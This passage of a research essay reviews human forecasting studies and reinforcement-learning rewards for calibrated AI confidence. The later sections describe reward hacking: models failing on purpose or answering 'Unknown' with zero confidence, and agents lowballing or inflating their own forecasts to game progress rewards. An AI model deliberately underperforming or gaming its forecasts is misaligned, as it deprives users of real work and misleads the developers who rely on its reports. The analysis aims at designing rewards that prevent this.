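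The harm looked more serious in *Making Judgments of Learning Either Enhances or Impairs Memory* (2024), in which Undorf and colleagues analyzed 17 experiments. They concluded that it was about as large and reliable as the benefit, although each effect reached statistical significance in only about half of the experiments.

One explanation for the benefit is that making a judgment draws attention to useful information, such as the connection between "eye" and "color". Unrelated pairs have no such connection to notice. That explanation fits the finding that predictions made before people see a pair don't improve their memory of it, which suggests that predicting has an effect only if it makes people examine the material.

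There are two main explanations for the harm. Making judgments may use attention that people need for studying, especially when the material is hard. Or repeated predictions may make people realize that they won't remember everything, so they concentrate on the easier pairs and neglect the others. The evidence for the second explanation is mixed. Janes and colleagues (2018) found an effect only when easy and hard pairs appeared in the same list, but Maxwell and Huff (2023) found one whether or not the list was mixed.

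Ingendahl's own experiments suggest that the harm comes partly from people changing how they study. When people were told which learning strategy to use, the harm disappeared. However, none of the main explanations accounts for all the results.

The type of test also matters. Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that judging words one at a time helped people recognize them later but impaired their memory of the order in which the words had appeared. Ingendahl used general-knowledge facts, which are closer to schoolwork, and found that the judgments had no effect on short-answer or multiple-choice tests. The large benefit for related word pairs is therefore weak evidence about whether forecasting would improve complicated work.

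### Forecasting exam marks

Predicting an exam result is closer to an agent forecasting its final score, but studies of exam predictions mostly measure whether students' forecasts improve, not whether forecasting improves their marks. Hacker, Bol and colleagues (2000), in *Test Prediction and Performance in a Classroom Context*, followed students who predicted their exam results over a semester. The strongest students forecast fairly accurately and got better at it, while the weakest were badly overconfident both before and after taking the exams. Students' forecasts depended more on their earlier forecasts than on their earlier marks, and neither much affected how they prepared for the next exam.

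Miller and Geraci (2011), in *Training Metacognition in the Classroom*, offered students extra credit for accurate predictions. With little feedback, this improved neither the predictions nor the marks. In a second study, students also received more concrete feedback on their predictions, and the weaker students' predictions became more accurate, but their exam marks didn't improve. A student who can predict a poor result more accurately may still not know what to study or have time to study it.

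Experience alone may not correct the forecasts either. In *Even After Thirteen Class Exams, Students Are Still Overconfident*, Foster, Was and colleagues (2017) found that students still predicted marks that were too high at the end of a course with thirteen exams. The students made too little use of their earlier marks, though the average of those marks was an obvious starting point. A report card or a simple recalibration, like those researchers have tried with language models, supplies past results without relying on the forecaster to remember them.

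### Forecasting completion times

People also tend to predict that they will finish projects sooner than they do. In *Finishing on Time*, Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010) tested whether optimistic predictions make people finish earlier. They led some participants to make earlier predictions than others, for example by giving them an early date to start their estimate from. They did this because people who expect to finish early may have less to do, which could explain an early finish even if the prediction had no effect.

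When people could do a task in one continuous session, those with more optimistic predictions finished sooner. On longer projects with several stages and chances for interruption, an optimistic prediction led people to start sooner, but its influence faded and they didn't finish sooner.

An agent's run has features of both kinds of task. The agent usually works without a break, but a large program has many stages, and a forecast from the first hour may have little influence on the work a week later. If agents respond as people do, researchers should measure both the finished work and any burst of activity just after the forecast, because an agent that runs more tests right after a low forecast may still end up with the same score.

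### Showing students a predicted result

Universities also make forecasts for their students. Purdue University's Course Signals used students' marks, academic background and activity in the online course system to estimate how likely they were to do badly in a course. Students saw the result as a red, yellow or green light, and instructors could send them advice.

*Course Signals at Purdue* (Arnold and Pistilli, 2012) reported that students who took courses using Course Signals were more likely to stay at the university, and that those who took two or more were the most likely to stay. Michael Caulfield and Alfred Essa pointed out in 2013 that the causation could run the other way. Students who stay longer take more courses, so they have more chances to take one that uses Course Signals. In *Can We Improve Retention Rates by Giving Students Chocolates?*, Essa reproduced the pattern with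 simulated students and a treatment that had no effect.

For example, suppose 100 students start university and 20 leave after the first term. Each term, a random half of the students still enrolled take one course that uses the system, and the system has no effect on anyone.

| Courses taken with the system | Students who left | Students who stayed | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 67% |
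| 1 | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

Students who left after one term couldn't have taken two of the courses, so the group with two contains only students who stayed. The same error could arise with agents. If an agent makes a forecast every hour, runs that crash early will have fewer forecasts and usually lower scores, so a correlation between the number of forecasts and the final score wouldn't show that forecasting helped.

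Randomized trials avoid this problem, and their results have been less impressive. *Early Warning Systems for More Effective Student Counselling in Higher Education* (Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues, 2022) tested a system that showed student counselors at a large Dutch university which first-year students were at risk. The system identified students at risk, but giving this information to counselors neither reduced dropout nor improved students' academic results, possibly because the counselors had no effective way to help.

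In that trial, counselors received the predictions. In *Predict or Describe?*, Valle, Antonenko and colleagues (2021) tested showing predictions to students themselves. They randomly assigned graduate students in an online statistics course to see a dashboard with predictions, a dashboard that only described their progress, or no dashboard. The predictions reduced students' anxiety about interpreting statistics compared with no dashboard. The main outcomes were anxiety and motivation, so the trial offers little evidence on whether seeing a predicted result improves marks.

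### What could carry over to language models

Psychologists don't agree on why questions change behavior. Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect*, sort the proposed explanations into four groups:

- The question brings people's attitudes to mind, and they act on them.
- People feel uncomfortable about the gap between what they think they should do and what they have done.
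- Having answered the question makes the later decision easier.
- The question leads people to form an intention or a plan.

Spangenberg and colleagues found varying degrees of support for all four explanations across 104 studies, but Wood and colleagues found little support for those based on attitudes, discomfort or ease. It isn't clear what causes the effect in people, so any comparison with language models is tentative.

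Attention to gaps could plausibly carry over to agents, because it doesn't depend on wanting to look good or feeling uncomfortable. The word-pair experiments suggest that any benefit will depend on whether the agent examines its work before answering. Quickly predicting "80" without checking might have no more effect than a prediction made before seeing the words.

Planning could also help agents for a similar reason. A written plan to test leap years before adding new features gives the agent an instruction it can follow later. But plans help people partly by reminding them to act and helping them fit the action into their day. A written plan doesn't help an agent that would have tested leap years anyway.

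A change of goal may harm people's memory for difficult word pairs, and agents could face a similar risk. An agent that forecasts it can't finish everything might concentrate on the features it finds easy. This could be a sensible use of limited time if the final score is the percentage of tests passed, but if the program has to meet every requirement to pass, abandoning the hardest feature guarantees failure.

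Commitment is harder to compare between people and language models. People may act on a prediction because breaking it would threaten their self-image, and managers have more practical reasons to meet their forecasts when their employers judge them on the results. A language model may also stay consistent with a forecast it has written, but it would do so for bad forecasts as well as good ones.

Other effects depend more clearly on human motives and limits. The students in Finney and colleagues' experiment had little reason to try hard, so asking about their effort could increase it. Buehler and colleagues' participants could put off starting a project, while an agent normally starts as soon as it receives the task. When people have a fixed number of seconds to study, making a judgment can also distract them. A one-line forecast uses very little of an agent's budget, although a long review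 of its work could use resources it needs to finish.

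## Training agents to forecast accurately

Students' forecasts improved little over thirteen exams, but a language model can get much more practice. In reinforcement learning, a developer can compare each forecast with the result and reward the model for accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way on 20,000 questions, with 32 attempts at each. The danger is that a model can also make its forecasts more accurate by failing on purpose, rather than by learning when it will fail.

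### Rewarding the answer and the forecast together

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, so the reward does not discourage the model from expressing certainty when it is guessing.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how this kind of training affects agents that use tools. They looked at questions that a small model got wrong without tools, with tools, and with tools after training. On one set of factual questions, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 88 percent without tools to 95 percent after it had trained to search the web. On mathematics problems, training with a code interpreter lowered it from 97 to 89 percent. Xuan and colleagues suggest that noisy search results encourage false certainty, while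 running code gives the agent clear feedback.

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The model writes an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*z* − (*q* − *z*)².

The second term is the Brier penalty. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a correct answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. Lowering the confidence to 0.1 raises the reward for the wrong answer to −0.01.

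The table compares RLCR with ordinary training for correctness on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both versions were trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs from many training questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

| Test questions | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
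|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar sets | correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Asking the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

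### When failing on purpose pays

A model trained with RLCR could avoid the Brier penalty entirely by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Whether this earns more reward than trying to answer correctly depends on how heavily the reward weights correctness relative to forecast accuracy.

Suppose a success earns *w*, and the squared forecast error is subtracted whether or not the agent succeeds. An agent that tries its best has a chance *p* of succeeding. If it forecasts honestly, its expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), the term left over in the earlier proof that the Brier score rewards honesty. Its expected reward is therefore

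*wp* − *p*(1 − *p*).

If it fails on purpose and forecasts 0, it earns nothing for success but pays no penalty, so its reward is 0. Trying pays only if *wp* is greater than *p*(1 − *p*), which means

*w* > 1 − *p*.

An agent might have a 60 percent chance of rebuilding a program well enough to pass. With *w* = 1, an honest attempt earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, while submitting a broken program and forecasting 0 earns 0. With *w* = 0.3, the honest attempt earns 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06, so submitting the broken program is better. At that *w*, trying is better only when the chance of success is above 70 percent. If the evaluation gives a percentage instead of a pass or fail, the agent may have more options, such as deliberately lowering its score to match its forecast.

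If some of the agent's attempts happen to be careless failures with low forecasts, and these earn more reward than its honest attempts, training makes them more common, even if the agent never works out why they earn more.

A low *w* can also penalize improvement. With *w* = 0.3, an agent's expected reward falls from −0.06 to −0.12 when its chance of success rises from 10 to 30 percent. Training could therefore push an agent away from a skill it has only started to learn.

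RLCR sets *w* to 1, which reduces the expected reward to *p*². This always rises with the chance of success, so the agent still gains by trying to succeed, but on hard tasks the incentive is weak. Raising the chance of success from zero to 10 percent adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 when the reward is for correctness alone. Setting *w* to 2 gives *p* + *p*², which preserves the full incentive to succeed and still rewards honest forecasts. That may be a better choice for long tasks that an agent rarely completes.

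With *w* = 0, failing on purpose always scores at least as well as trying. Damani and colleagues tested this by taking a model they had already trained for accuracy and training it further with only the Brier penalty. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration was perfect.

Applying the reward only to the analysis and the confidence figure, and not to the answer that came before them, avoided the collapse. Accuracy stayed at 62.0 percent and the calibration error was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. With a mid-task forecast, the reward would be less completely separated from the task itself, because the agent can read its forecast while it does the rest of the work.

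### Why a logarithmic penalty is riskier

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. Its penalty is −ln *q* if the agent succeeds and −ln(1 − *q*) if it fails. For an honest forecast of 60 percent, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.67. With *w* = 1 and a reward of one point for success, the expected reward is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. The agent would do better to fail on purpose and forecast zero, for a reward of zero. Trying gives a higher expected reward only if the agent's chance of success is above about 65 percent.

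A larger *w* lowers that threshold, but no fixed value removes it. For a task with a 1 percent chance of success, *w* would have to be more than 5.6, and harder tasks would require a still higher value. The squared error never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty for succeeding after a forecast near 0 has no upper limit.

Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then had to predict the next one. The instructions let it give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure. With the Brier penalty, the model predicted 34.4 percent of the draws correctly. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time and got none right.

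The same penalty didn't cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5 percent, compared with 62.1 percent for RLCR. A reward that favors deliberate failure doesn't always produce it, perhaps because the model rarely happens to try that strategy during training.

### Rewards that don't pay for failure

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behavior "confidence reward hacking" and work out which rewards rule it out. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. There are three conditions:

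- As confidence rises, *f* never falls and *g* never rises.
- The slopes of the two functions satisfy *f*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) = *g*′(*c*)/*c*. This makes the gain from a slightly higher forecast cancel the loss exactly when the forecast equals the true chance of success.
- When confidence is close to 0, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions make honest forecasts optimal, and the third makes it worthwhile to try. The third is also easy to check. Under RLCR, a correct answer with a confidence of 0 earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with that confidence, so the reward just meets the condition. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, the correct answer earns 1 − 2 = −1, and the reward fails. A logarithmic penalty also fails, because it grows without limit as the confidence in a correct answer approaches 0.

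Rewards of this kind can also be interpreted as a set of bets. A bet with threshold *t* wins 1 if the agent succeeds and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) if it fails, so it is worth taking only if the chance of success is above *t*. Forecasting 70 percent amounts to taking every bet with a threshold below 70 percent. RLCR multiplies each bet's win and loss by 2(1 − *t*). An agent that fails on purpose can earn at most zero, by declining every bet, while an agent with a real chance of success can earn more than that on average by taking only the bets in its favor.

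Tan and colleagues tested the theory on three small models. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question. Removing them made some questions much harder by taking away facts the model needed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
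| RLCR with the penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty, about one-fifth weight | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Doubling the penalty is equivalent to setting *w* to 0.5, so in theory the model should give up on questions it has less than a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. It gave up more on harder questions. Compared with training for correctness only, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. In theory, the weakened logarithmic penalty gives the model no reason to give up when its chance of success is above about 0.5 percent, and accuracy hardly changed with this penalty.

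The size of the effect depended on the task and the model. On a set of advanced mathematics problems, both the doubled and the full logarithmic penalties reduced Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy to almost zero. On the original HotpotQA questions, neither made much difference. Qwen 3 4B declined to answer fewer than 1 percent of the advanced problems under either penalty. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when the behavior appears.

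Deliberate failure can make a model's forecasts look better. With RLCR, Google's Gemma 4 E2B answered 41.9 percent of the modified HotpotQA questions correctly. With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell to 29.8 percent, but AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.90 and the Brier score improved from 0.21 to 0.12. A developer who looked only at the forecast scores would pick the model that fails more often. Overall accuracy could also rise during training even as the model gives up on hard questions, so developers should compare accuracy at each level of difficulty with that of a model trained without the forecast reward.

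Developers can also choose a safe reward that punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence. One such reward gives *f*(*c*) = *c* for a correct answer and *g*(*c*) = *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, so a wrong answer given with 99 percent confidence scores −3.6. Models trained with such rewards tended to be less overconfident. However, a reward that is safe in theory can still reduce accuracy in practice. Qwen 2.5 3B answered 33 percent of the easier advanced mathematics problems correctly after training with the reward above, compared with 53 percent after training for correctness only.

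### Keeping every success above every failure

RLCR leaves no margin between the least confident correct answer and the least confident wrong one, since both earn 0. Xuan and colleagues call this a "safe failure" loophole and designed a reward that closes it:

- A correct answer earns 1 + *β*₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²).
- A wrong answer earns −*β*₂*q*².

Here *β*₁ and *β*₂ are positive numbers that set the weight of the forecast. A correct answer earns at least 1, and a wrong answer earns at most 0.

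When the two weights are equal, this is RLCR with a larger reward for success. An honest forecast has an expected reward of *p* + *βp*², so even a small improvement on a hard task raises the expected reward. When the weights differ, an honest forecast no longer maximizes the expected reward, so separating successes from failures does not by itself guarantee calibration. For example, if *β*₂ is twice *β*₁, an agent with a 60 percent chance of success maximizes its expected reward by forecasting 43 percent.

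Xuan and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to search Wikipedia before answering. Training for calibration lowered calibration error by up to 68 percent. With the margin-separated reward, AUROC rose by up to 17 percent, and accuracy was close to that of agents trained for correctness alone. These agents used tools over several steps, but the reward applied only to their confidence in the final answer.

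### Scoring every step against the final result

Hathidara extended the method to forecasts made during a run, scoring the agent's confidence at every step against the result of the whole run. If the run fails, a 70 percent forecast of success scores 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and a 20 percent forecast scores 0.96.

The agent makes six attempts at each task. Training reinforces a step if its attempt was more successful than the average attempt at that task, or if its forecast scored higher than the average. Success and forecast score have equal weight, as in RLCR. The results of the six attempts are enough to score the forecasts, so no one has to judge whether each action was correct.

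Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent on live household tasks from ALFWorld, using four variants of the Brier reward. The "spread" variant added a small bonus for forecasts away from 0 and 100 percent. The "dispersion" variants instead added a bonus for forecasts that differed from the task's average. The "balanced" variants gave successes and failures equal total weight. A control agent received rewards for success and for writing its confidence in the right format, but not for accurate forecasts.

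| Training | Tasks completed | Calibration error, all steps | AUROC, first three steps | Success rate of the most confident tenth of early steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.42 | 0.69 | 49% |
| Format only | 18.8% | 0.43 | 0.71 | 47% |
| Brier with spread | 19.4% | 0.12 | 0.76 | 56% |
| Balanced Brier | 19.7% | 0.11 | 0.77 | 61% |
| Brier with dispersion | 18.9% | 0.05 | 0.79 | 64% |
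| Balanced with dispersion | 20.3% | 0.05 | 0.74 | 66% |

Much of the large fall in calibration error came from the agent learning the base rate. Failed runs were longer than successful ones, so only 5.7 percent of all steps belonged to runs that succeeded. The agent's average forecast fell from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent. The last two columns are better evidence that the agent learned to tell promising runs from unpromising ones, though the improvement was modest.

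The spread bonus explains part of the remaining error. It makes the scoring rule improper, because the agent can earn more reward by moving its forecast towards 50 percent. For a step with a 6 percent chance of success, the agent maximizes its expected reward by forecasting about 18 percent. The agent trained with that variant gave an average forecast of 16 percent.

Task success stayed the same, so there was no sign of deliberate failure. But the control agent didn't improve at the tasks either. The experiment therefore offers little evidence on whether rewarding forecasts would slow the progress of an agent that was learning quickly.

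Hathidara also trained agents on recorded runs, where they couldn't change the result and so couldn't fail on purpose. On recordings of an online shopping task, training with six forecast rewards produced AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 without a forecast reward. One of the six was the absolute difference between forecast and result, which is not a proper scoring rule. But AUROC measures only ranking, so these results don't show that improper rules produce calibrated forecasts.

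### Learning which tasks will fail

To separate the effects of task difficulty, timing and the quality of the attempt, Hathidara calculated AUROC in four ways:

- Pooled AUROC compares every step from a successful run with every step from a failed run, whatever the task.
- Between-task AUROC replaces each forecast with the average forecast for its task, so only differences between tasks count.
- Within-task AUROC compares the steps of successful and failed attempts at the same task.
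- Depth-matched within-task AUROC compares only steps with the same number, such as the fifth step of a successful attempt and the fifth step of a failed attempt at the same task.

The agent in the earlier example forecasts 90 for every attempt at a small utility and 30 for every attempt at a large video toolkit. It could do well on the first two measures but would get exactly 0.5 on the other two.

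The step number helps predict the outcome because late steps come mostly from long, failed runs. A rule that ranked every earlier step above every later one, without using any forecasts, had a pooled AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on the trained agents' runs, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for the agents' own forecasts. Over the first three steps, the rule was no better than chance, so an agent whose forecasts do better there has learned more than how long it has been working.

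| AUROC | Untrained agent | Four trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first step | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between-task, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Within-task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Depth-matched within-task, all steps | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

Training mainly taught the agent to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent's most likely first forecast was 50 percent every time. The trained agents' first forecasts differed usefully between tasks, even though the agents had not yet seen the result of any action.

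Much of this knowledge was present before training. Once the untrained agent had received some feedback from its actions, it could rank tasks fairly well by their chance of success. If an overseer had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early forecasts, 36 percent of those tasks would have succeeded with the untrained agent and 35 to 36 percent with the trained ones.

Training did not reliably improve the agents' ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Hathidara chose within-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main test in advance, and none of the four agents passed it. On tasks where both the trained and untrained agents had mixed results, the trained agents did slightly worse, though not significantly. Those comparisons cover only 7 to 13 tasks each, too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss.

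The training method helps explain this result. When all six attempts at a task fail, the forecast reward pushes every forecast for that task towards 0. This teaches the agent to recognize hopeless tasks but not to tell good attempts from bad ones. Hathidara suggests that learning to do so would require a training signal that contrasts attempts at the same task.

TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, was a partial exception. After training, the agent's success rate rose from 15 to 26 percent. On games the agent played both before and after training, within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three, but showed no gain over the whole run. The trained agent's average within-task AUROC over the first three steps was 0.51, about the same as guessing, and an agent trained only to use the right format got 0.52. Hathidara therefore doesn't attribute the gain specifically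 to the forecast reward.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to stronger agents. A 14-billion-parameter version improved its pooled AUROC on ALFWorld from 0.70 to 0.73, which could easily be chance. In live online shopping, the 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on less than 2 percent of attempts, too few to measure within-task AUROC. Each variant in the ALFWorld comparison comes from a single training run, so a second run might rank them differently.

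### Problems with writing confidence as text

Several studies from 2026 question whether models should be trained to state their confidence as a written number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined the confidence that three reasoning models stated before any calibration training. The models stated a confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of cases, even though they were often wrong.

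Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the forecasts a model writes, and it strengthens each number in proportion to how often the model writes it. If the model writes "30 percent" once in a thousand responses, training has few chances to reward that forecast when it is right. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model had moved between a few common values without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39 percent lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 percent lower.

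One method adds a round of training on examples before reinforcement learning begins. Each example's confidence figure is the average of the model's success rate on that question and a score of 1 if that particular answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. The examples cover the confidence scale evenly. The model learns to state its confidence from both right and wrong answers, but it imitates the reasoning only in the right ones. This initial training improved calibration and ranking with five reinforcement learning methods, without reducing accuracy.

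*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same clustering. Models trained with RLCR used so few distinct values that an overseer could set only 12 to 15 different thresholds for accepting an answer. Writing a number also adds noise, because a model that gives 70 and 90 percent similar probabilities may write either. Fan and colleagues removed this noise by averaging the digits the model might have written, weighted by probability. This raised the AUROC of RLCR models on mathematics from 0.83 to 0.85, with no further training.

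Fan and colleagues then replaced the written number with two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The model's confidence is the probability of the first relative to the second. Training can adjust this figure directly instead of waiting for the model to try a better number. The resulting model was more accurate and better calibrated than those trained to write a number, and it let an overseer choose among hundreds of thresholds. An agent could produce such a figure at each step, but Fan and colleagues tested it only on finished mathematics and coding answers.

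RLCR may also reduce accuracy more than the original experiments suggested. Fan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 68 percent on mathematics with RLCR, compared with 71 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning. On code, it scored 55 percent with RLCR and 58 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) report a similar loss on mathematics for a Qwen model, from 56.9 to 54.8 percent, and a larger one for a version of Llama, from 59.5 to 52.1 percent. RLCR also left both models overconfident on unfamiliar questions.

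These losses don't contradict the proof that RLCR rewards honest effort, because the proof covers the best possible behavior, not how quickly a model learns it. The weak incentive on hard problems, where the expected reward grows only as *p*², may explain the losses. If so, a larger reward for success should recover some of the lost accuracy, but none of these experiments varied that reward alone.

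## Rewarding progress by the agent's own forecasts

A developer can also use forecasts to judge the agent's work, by rewarding steps that raise the expected score and penalizing steps that lower it. If the forecasts are honest and accurate, the agent can learn from these rewards which steps helped. But an agent that writes its own forecasts can also earn rewards by raising them without doing better work.

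### Forecasts as value estimates

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on, given how it usually behaves. If the only reward is the final score, an honest score forecast is an estimate of that value. The change between two forecasts then estimates how much the steps between them raised or lowered the expected score.

Suppose the agent rebuilding a program expects to score 60 before it starts. It takes four long steps and scores 75.

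| Step | What the agent does | Forecast before | Forecast after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes the command-line parser | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| 2 | Rewrites the file handling and breaks two features | 70 | 50 | −20 |
| 3 | Compares its output with the original program's and repairs both features | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| 4 | Makes a hurried change to the output format | 80 | 75 (actual score) | −5 |

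A common training method compares the final score with the average score of other attempts at the same task. If that average were 60, all four steps would each get +15 credit, including the one that broke two features. The forecasts divide the same 15 points among the steps according to what each one did.

This depends on the agent noticing the damage when it happens. If the agent didn't notice until step 3, its forecast would stay at 70 after step 2 and might fall during the check that revealed the problem, so the check would be penalized instead of the mistake. With accurate forecasts, these penalties average out over many runs, because the agent often finds nothing wrong during the same check and raises its forecast. Forecasts that barely predict the outcome, like the midpoint confidence of the web research agents, would assign credit mostly at random.

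### From labeled reasoning to agents

Process supervision, or feedback on individual steps, was first used on written reasoning. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) recounts that developers trained early process reward models, which score each step, on human labels. Later models learned from automatic labels. To label a step automatically, the developer has a model continue from it many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If eight of ten continuations succeed, the step gets a label of 0.8, a direct estimate of its value.

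*TRCA* (2026) notes that human labels require large-scale annotation and that automatic labels require many extra runs. Labeling 100 points in one agent run with eight continuations each takes 800 partial runs, equivalent to about 400 full ones. For a *MirrorCode* run that costs $2,600, the labels would cost about $1 million.

Feedback on steps is also most useful in long runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, explains that a single reward at the end gives less and noisier information about each step as runs get longer. It calls process supervision and credit assignment the central technical problem in training such agents.

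By 2025, researchers were training process reward models for agents. AgentPRM, for example, scores actions by their promise and their progress towards the goal. But *MileGPO* (2026) warns that these models need step labels and may become less accurate in situations unlike their training data. Many methods from 2026 therefore assign credit in other ways. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to judge the steps of a finished run. *AgentOPSD* (2026) continually estimates the chance of success and credits each turn by how much it changes that estimate. This method beat ordinary outcome-based training on ALFWorld's household tasks. Neither method requires the agent to write a forecast.

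### Why changes in forecasts are easy to exploit

Let *f*₀ be the agent's forecast before the first step and *f*₁ to *f*ₙ the later ones. If the agent earns the change in its forecast at every step, the total is

(*f*₁ − *f*₀) + (*f*₂ − *f*₁) + … + (*f*ₙ − *f*ₙ₋₁) = *f*ₙ − *f*₀.

The intermediate forecasts cancel, and the quality of the program doesn't appear in the result. The table compares two runs in which the agent does the same work and scores 80.

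| Forecasts | Reward for the changes | Reward if the true score replaces the last forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 75, 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 20, 50, 95 | 75 | 60 |

An agent could earn the maximum reward of 100 by forecasting 0 at the start and 100 at the end, even if the program didn't run.

Replacing the last forecast with the true score *s* makes the total reward *s* − *f*₀. Each additional point of score then earns a point of reward, whatever the first forecast was, so the agent still has an incentive to do good work. But lowering the first forecast by a point also earns a point and takes no work. If the two runs in the table were attempts at the same task, their average reward would be 35. The second run would be 25 points above average, so training would make its low first forecast more common.

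Some training methods credit a step only with the change that immediately follows it. If the agent forecasts 60, 80 and 95, then scores 75, the steps earn +20, +15 and −20. Training reinforces the two steps that ended in higher forecasts and discourages the last one, which may have been good work. An agent can therefore learn to start low or to inflate its later forecasts, depending on how much of the later reward the method counts towards each step.

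Rewarding rises while ignoring falls would be worse still. An agent that forecast 50, 80, 50 and then 80 would earn 60 points for a net rise of 30, and it could repeat the pattern until the run ended.

### What the theory of reward shaping assumes

Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide learning, has a similar loophole. Klassen's (2016) slides describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start.

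Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer assigns every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might reflect how close the bicycle is to the goal. Moving from *s* to *s*′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Driving away now costs about as much as driving towards the goal earns. Over an endless run with γ below 1, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting situation. That total is the same however the agent behaves, so the best behavior without the extra reward is still the best behavior with it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, extra rewards of any other form could make worse behavior optimal.

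Klassen points out that learning would be easy if the potential equaled each situation's true value under the best possible behavior. An accurate forecast comes close to this, which makes forecasts attractive as a training signal.

Real runs end, however, and *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) explains that the extra reward then also depends on the potential of the last situation, which the agent can influence. One solution, which *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) attributes to Grześ, sets the potential to zero at the end. If the agent also receives its final score *s* as ordinary reward, then without discounting its total is

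*s* + (0 − *f*₀) = *s* − *f*₀.

This is the same total as before, except that the true score replaces the last forecast. But in the theorem, *f*₀ is a fixed property of the starting situation, like the bicycle's initial distance from the goal. An agent that writes its own forecast chooses *f*₀, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Later extensions of the theorem don't solve this problem. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews a version in which the potential can change during training. But if the potential depends on the learner itself, such as its current behavior, the best behavior under the new reward may not be the best for the original task.

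The developer could remove the advantage of lowballing by starting from a fixed number *c*, such as the average score on earlier attempts, and crediting the change from *c* to the first forecast. The first forecast then cancels like the others, and the total is *s* − *c*. But this total doesn't depend on the forecasts, so the reward gives the agent no reason to forecast honestly. The forecasts still determine each step's credit if the training method uses only immediate changes.

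### Agents that rate their own steps

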